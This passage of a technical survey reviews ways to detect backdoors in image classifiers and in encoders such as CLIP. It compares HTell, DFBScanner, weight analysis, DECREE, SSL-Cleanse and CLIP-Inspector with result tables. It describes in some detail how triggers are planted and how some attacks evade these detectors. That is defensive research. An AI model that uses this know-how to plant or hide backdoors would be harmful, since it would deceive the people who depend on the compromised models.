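Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, ran most of these methods on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean classifiers, alongside their own detector, HTell:

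| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-sum test | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| FreeEagle | 35.0% | 12.5% | 9 minutes |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 1.7 hours |
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% | 12 milliseconds |

The older methods did poorly. MM-BD flagged 35% of the backdoored models and 19% of the clean ones, which is only a modest improvement on random guessing, which would flag equal shares of both. BARBIE found most of the backdoored models but also flagged 137 of the 232 clean ones. Yu, Yin and colleagues suspect that the clean models, which they trained from many random starting points, varied more than BARBIE's boundaries allowed.

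The comparison comes from the winning method's developers. They retuned every competitor's threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture, which should have helped the older methods. But Yu, Fang and colleagues say MM-BD's developers had tested it on only a few architectures, so the wider benchmark may be harder. The two teams overlap, and their papers give identical percentages for BARBIE although their test sets differ in size. BARBIE's high false positive rate therefore seems to come from a single experiment.

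### Random vectors in place of images

HTell divides a classifier into a backbone, which computes features and makes up most of the network, and a head, which turns those features into logits. It skips the backbone and feeds random feature vectors directly into the head. If a backdoor has enlarged the region of feature space that belongs to the target class, an unusually large share of the random vectors should fall in that region.

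The vectors need to cover roughly the right region. HTell first passes 32 images of random noise through the backbone to see what range the features take. If they are never negative, it usually draws each component of the probe vectors uniformly between 0 and 1. If they take both signs, it draws them from a normal distribution centred at zero, with a standard deviation of at least a third of the largest value seen. For $N$ probe vectors, let $p_{n,i}$ be the probability that the head gives to class $i$ on probe $n$. The usual statistic is the average

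$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,i} .$$

HTell reports a backdoor if the largest $r_i$ exceeds a threshold, and names that class as the target. Since the averages add up to 1, an even response would give each class 0.1 with ten classes and 0.023 with 43. The threshold was 0.179 in one ten-class test and 0.081 in a 43-class test.

If the head is a single linear layer, uniform probes, which have a mean of 0.5 in every component, give class $i$ an average logit equal to its bias plus half its row sum. HTell is then close to the row-sum test, with the bias included. Probes centred at zero give a mean logit of $b_i$ and a variance of $\sigma^2 \lVert w_i \rVert^2$, so a class with a long weight vector gets some very high logits even if its row sum is not unusual.

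This fits the results on individual architectures. Yu, Yin and colleagues used eight kinds of patch to backdoor GoogLeNet models, which get uniform probes, and both the row-sum test and HTell found all 72 backdoors. On 72 PreactResNet-18 models, which get normally distributed probes, the row-sum test found none and HTell found 69. The backdoors left a trace in the last layer of both architectures, but it was visible in the row sums only for GoogLeNet.

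On the full benchmark, HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and flagged 9 of 426 clean ones, or 2.11%. It took about 13 milliseconds per model. The benchmark is unusually large, and the experiments together cover 14 architectures and 21 attacks.

The method that Yu, Yin and colleagues call data-free inspects a model without any real images, but they first trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the probe distribution, statistic and threshold for each architecture. A defender with an unfamiliar architecture would have to repeat some of that work, which the researchers acknowledge can be difficult.

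They also tested HTell without a trusted threshold. They mixed clean and backdoored models in various proportions and ranked them by largest response. Average precision, which is 100% if every backdoored model ranks above every clean one, stayed above 91% for all the architectures and mixtures they tried. Someone could use such a ranking to decide which models to inspect first, but not how many to inspect.

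HTell's basic rule works only when one class stands out. In an all-to-all backdoor, the trigger sends each class to a different target, so every class is a target and none is an outlier. For these models, Yu, Yin and colleagues compare the model's responses across all classes with the average responses of clean models. This version detected 693 of 700 all-to-all models and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones. It also detected 86 of 88 models with clean-label backdoors, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels, but it wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean models. In both cases the defender needs clean reference models and doesn't learn the target class.

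### Combining many measurements of the last layer

DFBScanner, the detector from Yu, Fang and colleagues, computes up to 62 indicators from the weights and biases of the last layer, without running the model. They include each class's average weight, the length of its weight vector, its bias and its similarity to the other classes. Most of the indicators are twelve basic measurements rescaled in various ways to show how far a class lies from the rest.

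DFBScanner averages the chosen indicators to give each class one anomaly score. It then compares these scores with the average scores for clean models of the same architecture and dataset, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. If the similarity is below the threshold, DFBScanner reports a backdoor and names the class with the highest score as the target. Because the comparison covers all the classes, it can also flag all-to-all backdoors, and it found all 120 in one test.

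Yu, Fang and colleagues use so many indicators because no single one works everywhere. On CIFAR-10, the best individual indicator identified the target class in 67.3% of backdoored models, compared with 94.3% on traffic signs. Choosing a set for each architecture and dataset worked better than using all 62, but it again requires labelled models, and they used 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones.

DFBScanner's headline result is a detection rate of 97.17% with a false positive rate of 0.95%, at about a millisecond per model. That false positive rate comes from a smaller test set with 210 clean models. On the full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner detected 97.22% of the backdoors but flagged 4.19% of the clean models. The 4.19% figure is the better estimate of the false positive rate.

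DFBScanner's indicators might work only on the attacks used to choose them. To test this, Yu, Fang and colleagues configured DFBScanner with a random half of the attacks and ran it on all of them. Compared with using every attack for configuration, the detection rate fell from 91.2% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and by one to two points on traffic signs and TinyImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 200 classes. This is encouraging, but the attacks left out came from the same well-known collection as the rest.

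DFBScanner can also work without labelled models if a defender has downloaded a batch of models, most of them clean, with the same architecture and training dataset. The defender compares the models and flags those that are unusually different from the rest. In tests with three backdoored models hidden in each group, DFBScanner detected 51 of 54 and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. Each group had at least 11 clean models, and usually more than 20, so this wouldn't help someone who has downloaded only one.

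Both fast detectors depend on traces that a backdoor leaves at the very end of the network. Their detection rates fell to between 2.5% and 65% when the attacker designed the backdoor to evade the detector.

### Learning from labelled models

A learned detector avoids the need to decide in advance which statistic should be unusual. Kolouri and colleagues optimise a small set of artificial images, called Universal Litmus Patterns, together with a classifier, so that clean and backdoored models give outputs that differ as much as possible on these images. Testing another model then takes a few forward passes and no real images.

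Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) also learns a set of queries, along with a classifier that predicts from the model's outputs whether it is backdoored. The defender first trains many clean and backdoored models, using a variety of triggers in the hope that an unknown attack will resemble some of them. Both methods need only the suspect model's outputs at test time, so a defender without access to its weights can use them. But the preparation takes a lot of computation, and an attacker may choose a backdoor unlike any in the collection.

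Later TrojAI rounds sometimes supplied only one clean and one backdoored model, far too few to train a detector. One low-data approach in the programme instead creates comparison models by distillation, training several new "student" models to imitate the suspect's outputs. It then statistically tests the differences between the students and the suspect. If the students learn only from ordinary images, they have little opportunity to copy behaviour that those images never activate. The defender doesn't need to collect reference models but has to train several students for every suspect.

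### Why the order of neurons matters

A detector can also learn directly from the weights, but it then has to account for the arbitrary order of the neurons. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes exactly the same function, but its weights are stored in a different order. A layer with 512 neurons has 512! such orderings, and networks trained from different random starting points will generally end up with different ones. Comparing the thousandth weight in one network with the thousandth in another is therefore meaningless, and an attacker could also shuffle the neurons on purpose.

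Summary statistics avoid the problem. The mean, maximum and norm of a set of weights don't depend on their order, and the singular values of a weight matrix don't change if its rows or columns are reordered. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computed such statistics for whole layers and for individual channels, since a backdoor may affect a few channels without noticeably changing the whole layer.

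The SRI team wanted a detector that could find its own statistics. Suppose a function of three weights must give the same answer in any order. Written out to second order, a general function has 13 coefficients: a constant, three for the individual weights and nine for their products. The requirement forces all three individual coefficients to be equal. Among the products, it leaves one coefficient for the squares and one for everything else, so the function becomes

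$$f(x) = \alpha + \beta\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) + \gamma\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2) + \eta\,(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3) .$$

Only four coefficients remain. With a thousand weights there would still be four, whereas a general function would have 1,001,001.

Real weight matrices are harder because their rows and columns can be reordered separately. Reese and colleagues report that ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights were too large for a 24 GB graphics card. For most models, the SRI team therefore went back to histograms of the weights and singular values, and used the order-independent network to combine information across layers.

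A simpler remedy is to sort the weights within each tensor by size, which makes them comparable across models but discards each weight's position in the tensor. In a method Reese and colleagues call linear weight analysis, the defender joins each model's sorted weights into one vector and trains a logistic regression to separate clean models from backdoored ones.

On networks trained from scratch for the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits, from 0.71 to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. Each task had 250 models, and the researchers held out 10% of them for testing, so each trial used only about 25 test models. They averaged the results over repeated trials.

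Many TrojAI models started from the same pretrained network, so their neurons were already in matching positions. For these models, sorting can throw away useful information. In the September 2022 image-classification round, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for ResNets and from 0.98 to 0.81 for vision transformers. For the round as a whole, though, the AUC was 0.99 with or without sorting.

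### How well weight analysis worked in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues give these AUCs for the vision rounds in which the teams analysed weights:

| | Object detection, August 2022 | Image classification, September 2022 | Object detection, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models for training / testing | 144 / 144 | 288 / 216 | 121 / 185 |
| ICSI weight statistics | – | – | 0.75 |
| SRI histograms | 0.88 | 0.68 | – |
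| Linear weight analysis | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Best other method in the comparison | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The linear detector achieved an AUC of 0.99 on image classifiers, compared with 0.86 for SRI's trigger inversion in the same round. That result used a reference model, whose weights were subtracted from those of the model being tested. Without the reference, the linear detector's AUC was 0.97 on the image classifiers and 0.90 on the August 2022 object detectors.

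Such a detector can fail suddenly, as the February 2023 result shows. Its AUC was 0.52, which is practically chance, and its cross-entropy was 1.14, considerably worse than giving every model a probability of 0.5. Reese and colleagues note that this round had a wider variety of triggers, which may have left inconsistent traces in the weights. Another method reached an AUC of 0.93, so it was possible to tell the models apart.

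The number of training models is a serious constraint. The linear method scores each weight by how well it alone separates clean from backdoored models, and keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUCs are furthest from 0.5. With 144 clean and 144 backdoored models, and ten million weights that contain no information about the backdoor, about 1,000 weights would still have AUCs more than 0.13 away from 0.5 by chance. The detector can easily fit these chance differences, so only results on held-out models are evidence that it works.

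SRI also tried analyzing gradients instead of weights. The gradients measure how the model's loss would change with each weight on images carrying candidate triggers. This raised the AUC on the image classifiers from 0.68 to 0.90, but the AUC on the February 2023 object detectors was 0.51, possibly because the candidate triggers didn't activate the real backdoors. Computing gradients also requires inputs, and not needing any is one of the main advantages of weight analysis.

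The ICSI team showed that, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger, weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. One explanation is that a large network has more spare capacity, so many changes too small to stand out can add up to a strong backdoor. But larger models also produce more features for the detector, which then needs more training examples, and the architectures in the comparison differed in other ways. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. Across the programme, Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably more successful than weight analysis, especially for the larger models of the later rounds.

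Weight analysis gives the defender a probability that a model is backdoored, but no trigger to test. Ordinary compression, such as pruning connections or storing weights at lower precision, can also change the weights in ways that resemble a backdoor. The method is fast once the detector has been trained, and Reese and colleagues suggest using it to screen many models, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. That would save time, but a backdoored model that the screening missed would never undergo inversion.

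### Whether invisible triggers leave traces inside the model

All these methods assume that a backdoor leaves some trace in the model, even if a person can't see the trigger in an image. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested how the visibility of a trigger relates to the trace it leaves. They measured ten attacks on four datasets, in 76 combinations of attack, dataset and share of poisoned images, all with ResNet-18.

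For each one they measured the change to the image, the separation between clean and triggered images in the model's features, and the concentration of the backdoor in particular channels. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, all for backdoors with success rates above 90%:

| Model | Change to the image | Separation in features | Largest response to the trigger | Largest channel influence |
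|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.0026 | 0.51 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| BppAttack | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.0151 | 0.05 | 3.9 | 9.9 |
| Grond | 0.0009 | 0.44 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Clean model | – | – | – | 6.1 |

The change to the image is measured as the mean squared difference between pixel values. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colour levels, changes the image about 1/29 as much as the visible patch does. Inside the model, it separates triggered images from clean ones as clearly as the patch does, and the strongest response of any channel is more than twice as large. Adap-Patch is designed to hide in feature space and largely does, but it requires the most conspicuous change to the image.

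The same pattern holds across the 76 combinations. Tajalli and colleagues ranked them by each measure and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Within each dataset, changes to the image had an average correlation of −0.09 with traces in the features and −0.28 with traces in the weights and channels. Triggers that are harder to see therefore don't leave smaller traces in the model, and have a weak tendency to leave larger ones. No attack had the smallest trace in all three places, even after Tajalli and colleagues excluded backdoors that mostly failed to work.

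This supports looking inside the model, but a defender can't necessarily find the traces that a researcher can measure. Measuring the separation in features or a channel's response requires triggered images, which the defender doesn't have. Channel influence, an upper bound on how strongly a channel can amplify differences in its input, depends only on the weights. On CIFAR-10, 4 of the 19 backdoored models, including both Grond models, scored lower on it than the clean one. One clean model is too few to tell how many of the other 15 would have looked suspicious.

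## Scanning encoders trained without labels

Most of the detectors described so far compare a classifier's classes, but an encoder has no classes. The attacker instead targets a region of feature space, and the defender may not know what task the encoder will be used for.

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks whose target is an image or a caption. For an encoder trained on images alone, the attacker chooses an image, say of a truck, and trains the encoder to give every triggered image nearly the same features as the chosen image. OpenAI trained CLIP, a widely used model with one encoder for images and one for text, on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its description get similar vectors. An attacker who backdoors CLIP's image encoder can target either an image or captions such as "a photo of a truck".

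CLIP users often don't train a classifier. In zero-shot classification, they write a caption for each class, and the model chooses the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. Feng and colleagues conclude that the usual scanners can't be applied here because there is no classifier to scan.

Learned detectors don't need classes, but they need a collection of encoders to train on. Feng and colleagues point out that one such detector, MNTD, would require 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored encoders, and that making a single backdoored encoder can take 48 hours. At that rate, making all 2,048 backdoored encoders one after another would take about 11 years.

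### DECREE: one search for the whole encoder

Feng and colleagues' own detector, DECREE, relies on a backdoored encoder producing very similar features for unrelated images that carry the trigger. In their test on 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images, adding a trigger raised the average cosine similarity between the images' features from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

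A defender can therefore search for a trigger without knowing the target. It's enough to find a small change that makes the features of different images nearly identical, wherever in feature space they end up. DECREE describes the trigger with a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$, as Neural Cleanse does. If $E$ is the encoder and $x'_p$ is image $x_p$ with the trigger added, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \lVert m \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \cos\big(E(x'_p),\, E(x'_q)\big) > 0.99 .$$

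The search starts from a random trigger. At each step, DECREE adds the current trigger to a batch of images, passes them through the encoder and averages the similarity over all pairs of outputs. It then adjusts the trigger's mask and pattern to bring that average above 0.99 while keeping the mask as small as possible.

Encoders take images of different sizes, so DECREE then divides the size of the mask by the largest size possible for that input to get a score. The largest size is 3 × 32 × 32, or 3,072, for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels and 150,528 for one of 224 × 224. A mask of size 114 on the smaller image scores 0.037. DECREE reports a backdoor if the score is below 0.1, which roughly means that the trigger takes up less than a tenth of the image.

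DECREE runs one search per encoder, which took 15 to 20 seconds on encoders trained on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse needed 5 to 10 minutes per classifier, plus about an hour to train the classifier. However, Neural Cleanse compares each class with the others in the same model, so a model doesn't look suspicious just because every class is easy to reach. DECREE can't make this comparison because it produces only one number per encoder, so its threshold has to come from outside the encoder being scanned.

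Feng and colleagues justify the 0.1 threshold by the size of plausible triggers. They planted white squares covering 2.4% to 19.1% of the image, and the backdoored encoders scored from 0.012 to 0.049. For the larger squares, the recovered trigger was smaller than the planted one, apparently because the encoder had learned only part of the pattern. Feng and colleagues consider triggers covering more than 20% of the image too conspicuous for an attacker to use. This is a reasonable argument that backdoored encoders will score below 0.1, but only tests on clean encoders can establish whether those will score above it.

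### DECREE's results by encoder type

Feng and colleagues tested 333 backdoored and 111 clean encoders. ImageNet, in the fourth row, is a large collection of photographs.

| Encoder and training data | Attacker's target | Backdoored encoders detected | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Image | 90 of 90 | 2 of 30 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | Image | 90 of 90 | 0 of 30 |
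| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Image | 45 of 45 | 0 of 15 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | Image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | Captions | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

In total, DECREE detected 330 of the 333 backdoors and flagged 2 of the 111 clean encoders, with an AUC of 0.998. The three backdoors it missed were all aimed at captions. Feng and colleagues explain that an attacker uses many captions for the same word, such as "a blurry photo of a truck" and "a good photo of a truck", so the triggered images are less tightly grouped. A slightly higher threshold would have caught these three, but a defender would have to know what sort of target to expect.

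The test set favoured the detector in some respects. When the target was an image, Feng and colleagues kept only backdoors with an attack success rate of at least 99% in a downstream classifier. The standard trigger was a white square in the lower right corner. Green and purple squares gave average scores of 0.082 and 0.081, compared with 0.037 for white, so changing the colour alone moved the average most of the way to the detection threshold. Each colour had only five encoders.

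Experiments with DECREE suggest that it depends less on an encoder's training data than *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) implies. That paper, which is about checking individual images, counts DECREE among the defences that depend on this data. But fifty images gave nearly the same score as the usual 1,000, and photographs from another dataset, STL-10, separated clean from backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders about as well as CIFAR-10 images did. The tests on CLIP also had to use other images, because CLIP's training data isn't public.

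DECREE shares Neural Cleanse's assumption that one compact pattern works on every image. Some attacks that don't fit this assumption seem to work poorly on encoders anyway. When Feng and colleagues tried to plant WaNet's warp in an encoder, the attack success rate on STL-10 was 10.2%, about chance for ten classes, while the patch version of the same attack reached 99.7%. But other attacks have evaded the small-pattern test, and Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) report in *SSL-Cleanse* that DECREE was about 50% accurate on two of them.

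### SSL-Cleanse: clusters in place of classes

SSL-Cleanse restores the comparison between classes by using clusters of features in place of classes. An encoder trained without labels still tends to give similar features to images of the same kind of thing, so a defender can pass a set of unlabelled images through it, group the features into clusters and treat each cluster as a class. For each cluster, the defender can then search for a trigger that moves images from the other clusters into it.

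The defender first has to decide how many clusters there are. SSL-Cleanse tries a range of numbers and calculates how well each one fits, using the silhouette score. For one image $i$, this is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}} ,$$

where $a(i)$ is the average distance to the other images in its cluster and $b(i)$ is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 if the image fits its own cluster well and negative if it would fit better elsewhere. SSL-Cleanse averages the score over all images, plots it against the number of clusters and looks for the bend in the curve.

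Noise can shift the bend in the curve and so give the wrong number of clusters. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the standard method of finding the bend gave 20 clusters. Zheng and colleagues smoothed the curve by averaging neighbouring points and got 100. They report that this improved detection accuracy by 30%, to 80%, so detection depends heavily on the number of clusters. They could check their result against the known number of classes, but for an encoder trained on hundreds of millions of assorted web images, there may be no correct number.

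Once it has the clusters, SSL-Cleanse runs a trigger search for each of them. It takes an image $x_i$ from the candidate cluster and an image from another cluster, adds the trigger to the second one to get $x'_j$, and minimises

$$-\cos\big(E(x_i),\, E(x'_j)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

The first term brings the triggered image close to the candidate cluster, and the second keeps the mask small. SSL-Cleanse repeats the search with a penalty on $\lVert m \cdot \Delta \rVert_1$, which measures the total strength of the added pattern rather than the area it covers. A faint pattern over the whole image has a large mask but a low total strength, so the second search can find triggers that the first would miss.

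Finally, SSL-Cleanse applies the outlier test from Neural Cleanse to both lists of triggers. It reports a backdoor if any cluster's trigger is so small or faint that its anomaly index is above 2.

Zheng and colleagues tested 600 clean and 600 backdoored encoders, all with the ResNet-18 architecture. The attackers in their experiments could only add poisoned images to the training data and had no control over the training itself. Combining the results for three methods of self-supervised training gives these rates:

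| Training data | Trigger | Backdoored encoders detected | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 66% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faint, whole image | 75% | 9% |
| ImageNet-100 | Patch | 72% | 15% |
| ImageNet-100 | Faint, whole image | 87% | 16% |

SSL-Cleanse detected 75% of the backdoors and flagged 12% of the clean encoders, for an overall accuracy of 81.3%. This is much lower than DECREE's result, but SSL-Cleanse had a harder test. The patch backdoors in that test had attack success rates of only 32% to 48%, which should make them harder to detect, and Feng and colleagues would have excluded all of them.

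The larger number of clusters probably explains the higher false positive rate on ImageNet-100, especially because SSL-Cleanse tests each cluster twice. SSL-Cleanse also needs more images than DECREE. Zheng and colleagues used a sample 10% the size of the training set, which is more than 12,000 images for ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, reducing this to 5% lowered accuracy from 80% to 71%. Scanning an ImageNet-100 encoder took about 20 minutes.

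### CLIP-Inspector: backdoors outside the encoder

Both methods assume that the backdoor is in the encoder. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the backdoor is elsewhere. An organisation sends its data to a training service, which adapts CLIP to the organisation's classes by prompt tuning. The service leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trains a small network that produces a few extra vectors for each image. These vectors go into the text prompt alongside the class name, so each class's description changes slightly with the image.

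A dishonest service can plant a backdoor in this small network. Jindal and colleagues show that the image features of triggered and clean images then largely overlap, while the prompt vectors collapse into one cluster and pull the text features towards the target class. DECREE would give the same score whether or not the network is backdoored, because the image encoder it examines is the same in both cases.

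CLIP-Inspector goes back to searching class by class. A zero-shot classifier has no output layer, but it does have a list of class names, and that turns out to be enough. For each candidate class $c$, the defender looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[\, l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{k \ne c} l_k(x+\delta) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255} ,$$

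where $l_k$ is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class $k$. The bound allows each colour value to change by at most 4 levels out of 255, which is practically invisible. Neural Cleanse asks for the smallest trigger that works. CLIP-Inspector fixes the size and measures how well the best trigger of that size works.

The images in $D$ don't have to be related to the task. Jindal and colleagues used 1,000 unlabelled images from a public collection and left out any that belonged to the candidate classes. Unrelated images work because the backdoor is meant to send any triggered image to the target class. The defender also needs the model's weights and a list of classes the attacker might have chosen.

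For each class, CLIP-Inspector records the share of held-out images that the perturbation moves to that class, and the average loss during the search. In a backdoored model trained on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the perturbation for the target class moved 95% of the images, while the best one for any other class moved 28%. The two measurements form a single score,

$$S(c) = z_{\text{ASR}}(c) - z_{\text{loss}}(c) ,$$

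where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the average for all the classes. CLIP-Inspector standardises $S$ in the same way and reports a backdoor if the highest value is at least 2.

As with Neural Cleanse, a threshold of 2 would be too low on its own. With 50 classes, the same rough calculation gives a false alarm on about 68% of clean models. Jindal and colleagues mention in their supplement that they treat a score as invalid if the perturbation moves less than half of the images. This condition probably prevents many false alarms, but it isn't part of the algorithm in the main paper.

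### How well CLIP-Inspector works

Jindal and colleagues prompt-tuned one clean and four backdoored models on each of ten datasets. The triggers were a faint whole-image perturbation, a visible overlay, a warp and a sparse pattern covering about 3% of the pixels. They compared CLIP-Inspector with Neural Cleanse and Pixel-Backdoor, which looks for triggers that change as few pixels as possible.

| | CLIP-Inspector | Pixel-Backdoor | Neural Cleanse |
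|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.973 | 0.687 | 0.495 |
| Target classes identified, out of 40 | 37 | 24 | 4 |
| Other classes flagged | 3 | 55 | 140 |
| Time to scan 50 classes | Under 1 hour | 8 hours | 6 hours |

CLIP-Inspector flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models and 1 of the 10 clean ones, so it judged 47 of the 50 models (94%) correctly. The separate counts are more informative than the overall accuracy, because a detector that flagged every model would have been 80% accurate. With only ten clean models, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

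Neural Cleanse did no better than chance, which isn't surprising given that most of the triggers covered the whole image. Some of the difference in speed comes from the settings, because Jindal and colleagues ran the older methods for five passes over the images and their own for one.

CLIP-Inspector's limit of 4/255 is also the limit for the faint perturbation, so the search suits that attack particularly well. But it also found the target class in all ten models with the visible overlay, which changes some pixels by at least ten times that limit, so the search can evidently succeed without reproducing the attacker's trigger.

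A repair experiment gives further evidence that the recovered perturbations are related to the real backdoors. Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models on correctly labelled images with the recovered perturbation added. The attackers' triggers then worked on 6% of images on average, down from 84%. Fine-tuning with a random perturbation reduced the figure only to 53%, and fine-tuning with the perturbation recovered for a wrong class reduced it only to 47%.

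These recovered perturbations are also why the scan needs about 1,000 images. On models with the faint trigger, the perturbation for the target class moved an average of 95% of images into that class when the search used 1,000 images, 89% with 500 and 60% with 100. The three figures were 84%, 53% and 1% for UCF101, a dataset of human actions, but all close to 100% for ImageNet.

All three wrong decisions involved datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart. CLIP-Inspector flagged the clean model for FGVC (aircraft variants) and missed one backdoored model for textures and one for EuroSAT (satellite images). The counts for individual classes suggest that it also flagged a second EuroSAT model because of the wrong class. Jindal and colleagues think ambiguous classes reduce the gap between the target class and the others. They argue that models with such classes perform too poorly to be worth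 attacking.

That argument is convincing for aircraft, where the clean model's accuracy was 37%, but not for satellite images. The EuroSAT model was 91% accurate on the classes it had been tuned for, and its accuracy was low only on new classes, at 48%. The number of classes may also be part of the problem. With EuroSAT's ten classes, no value can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, whereas with 50 classes the limit is 6.9. A threshold of 2 therefore leaves much less room for the target to stand out when there are few classes.

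### Scanning the encoder or the downstream classifier

CLIP-Inspector examines the complete classifier, including the class names and everything the training service added, so it can find backdoors that an encoder scan would miss. In a small additional test, Jindal and colleagues planted three patterns in CLIP's image encoder itself, and CLIP-Inspector identified the target class each time.

A seemingly simpler approach is to build a downstream classifier on any suspicious encoder and scan that, but it is difficult to choose the classifier's task. Feng and colleagues backdoored a CIFAR-10 encoder with a picture of the digit one as the target, then trained three classifiers on it. They scanned each with Neural Cleanse, which flags a model that scores above 2, and ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to see whether they can force a particular label and flags a model that scores above 0.88.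 Zheng and colleagues did the same with two backdoors aimed at airplanes.

| Backdoor | Downstream task | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, aimed at the digit one | House numbers | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| | STL-10 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| | Traffic signs | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| Patch, aimed at airplanes | CIFAR-10 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| | STL-10 | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| | Traffic signs | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| Faint, whole image, aimed at airplanes | CIFAR-10 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
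| | STL-10 | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| | Traffic signs | 1.16 | 0.37 |

The scanners found the backdoor in only two of the nine classifiers. Those two classifiers had the attacker's target as a class, and their scores were mostly just above the thresholds. Both scanners missed the backdoor whenever the target class was absent. A defender who tested the encoder on traffic signs would have approved it, and someone else could then have used it to read house numbers.

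The scanners can also miss a backdoor when its target class is in the task. STL-10 includes airplanes, but the scanners missed both airplane backdoors there. They also missed the whole-image trigger on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which the attacker planted it. Each row is based on a single classifier, so the table is better evidence that this approach can fail than of how often it does.

A backdoor may still do damage when its target is missing from the task, because triggered images have nearly identical features and a classifier will tend to give them the same label. Zheng and colleagues report an attack success rate of 38% on traffic signs for encoders backdoored on CIFAR-10, which has no sign classes, so the classifier must have been labeling triggered images as some sign. This makes the low scores for traffic signs more worrying, since they don't necessarily mean that the classifier is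 safe for that task.

Scanning the encoder avoids having to choose a task. One scan can protect everyone who later uses the encoder, and it needs no labels. But DECREE doesn't identify the target, and SSL-Cleanse identifies only a cluster of images. Neither can detect a backdoor in a part that someone adds later, or one that becomes active only after fine-tuning, so a buyer who receives a finished classifier should scan the whole classifier. A repository that distributes encoders has few alternatives to scanning the encoders themselves.

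### Thresholds and larger encoders

It isn't clear how well DECREE's threshold of 0.1 works for encoders other than those used to test it. Of the 111 clean encoders in the test, 75 were trained on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues made their CLIP encoders by fine-tuning a downloaded model, so the clean ones are probably more alike than independently trained encoders would be. Some clean encoders also give unrelated images more similar features than others do, so they should need a smaller change to reach an average similarity of 0.99.

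The defender can instead compare the suspect encoder with a similar one they trust. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) applies DECREE to CLIP in this way, and the triggers recovered from backdoored models were about a tenth the size of the one from a clean model with the same architecture. A gap that large would make the exact threshold unimportant, but the defender needs a suitable trusted encoder. *Lie Detector* (2025) proposes comparing models from two providers and using their disagreements to search for a trigger. Neither model has to be trusted in advance, but the defender must obtain a version of the same model from each provider.

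Researchers have also tested these methods mainly on small encoders. The 1,200 encoders in the SSL-Cleanse experiments all have about 11 million parameters, and the largest in the DECREE experiments has 38 million. The largest version of DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta released in 2023, has about 1.1 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues compared three architectures trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, and both false alarms came from the smallest. But the three differ in size by only a factor of about two, too narrow a range to predict how the score would behave in an encoder almost thirty times larger than any they tested.

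## Checking each image when the model is in use

A defender who checks each image as it arrives doesn't have to guess the trigger, because an image used in an attack contains it. An alarm is evidence that the image contains a trigger and that the model has a backdoor.

In return, the defender has to make a decision about every image. A model scan finishes before deployment, but the first image with the trigger that an input check processes may be part of a real attack. If the check misses that image, or flags it after the car has driven past the stop sign, it is too late to prevent the harm. The system therefore has to hold back each prediction until the check finishes, and it needs a way to handle flagged images, such as rejecting them or sending them to a person.

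### Blending and brightening the image

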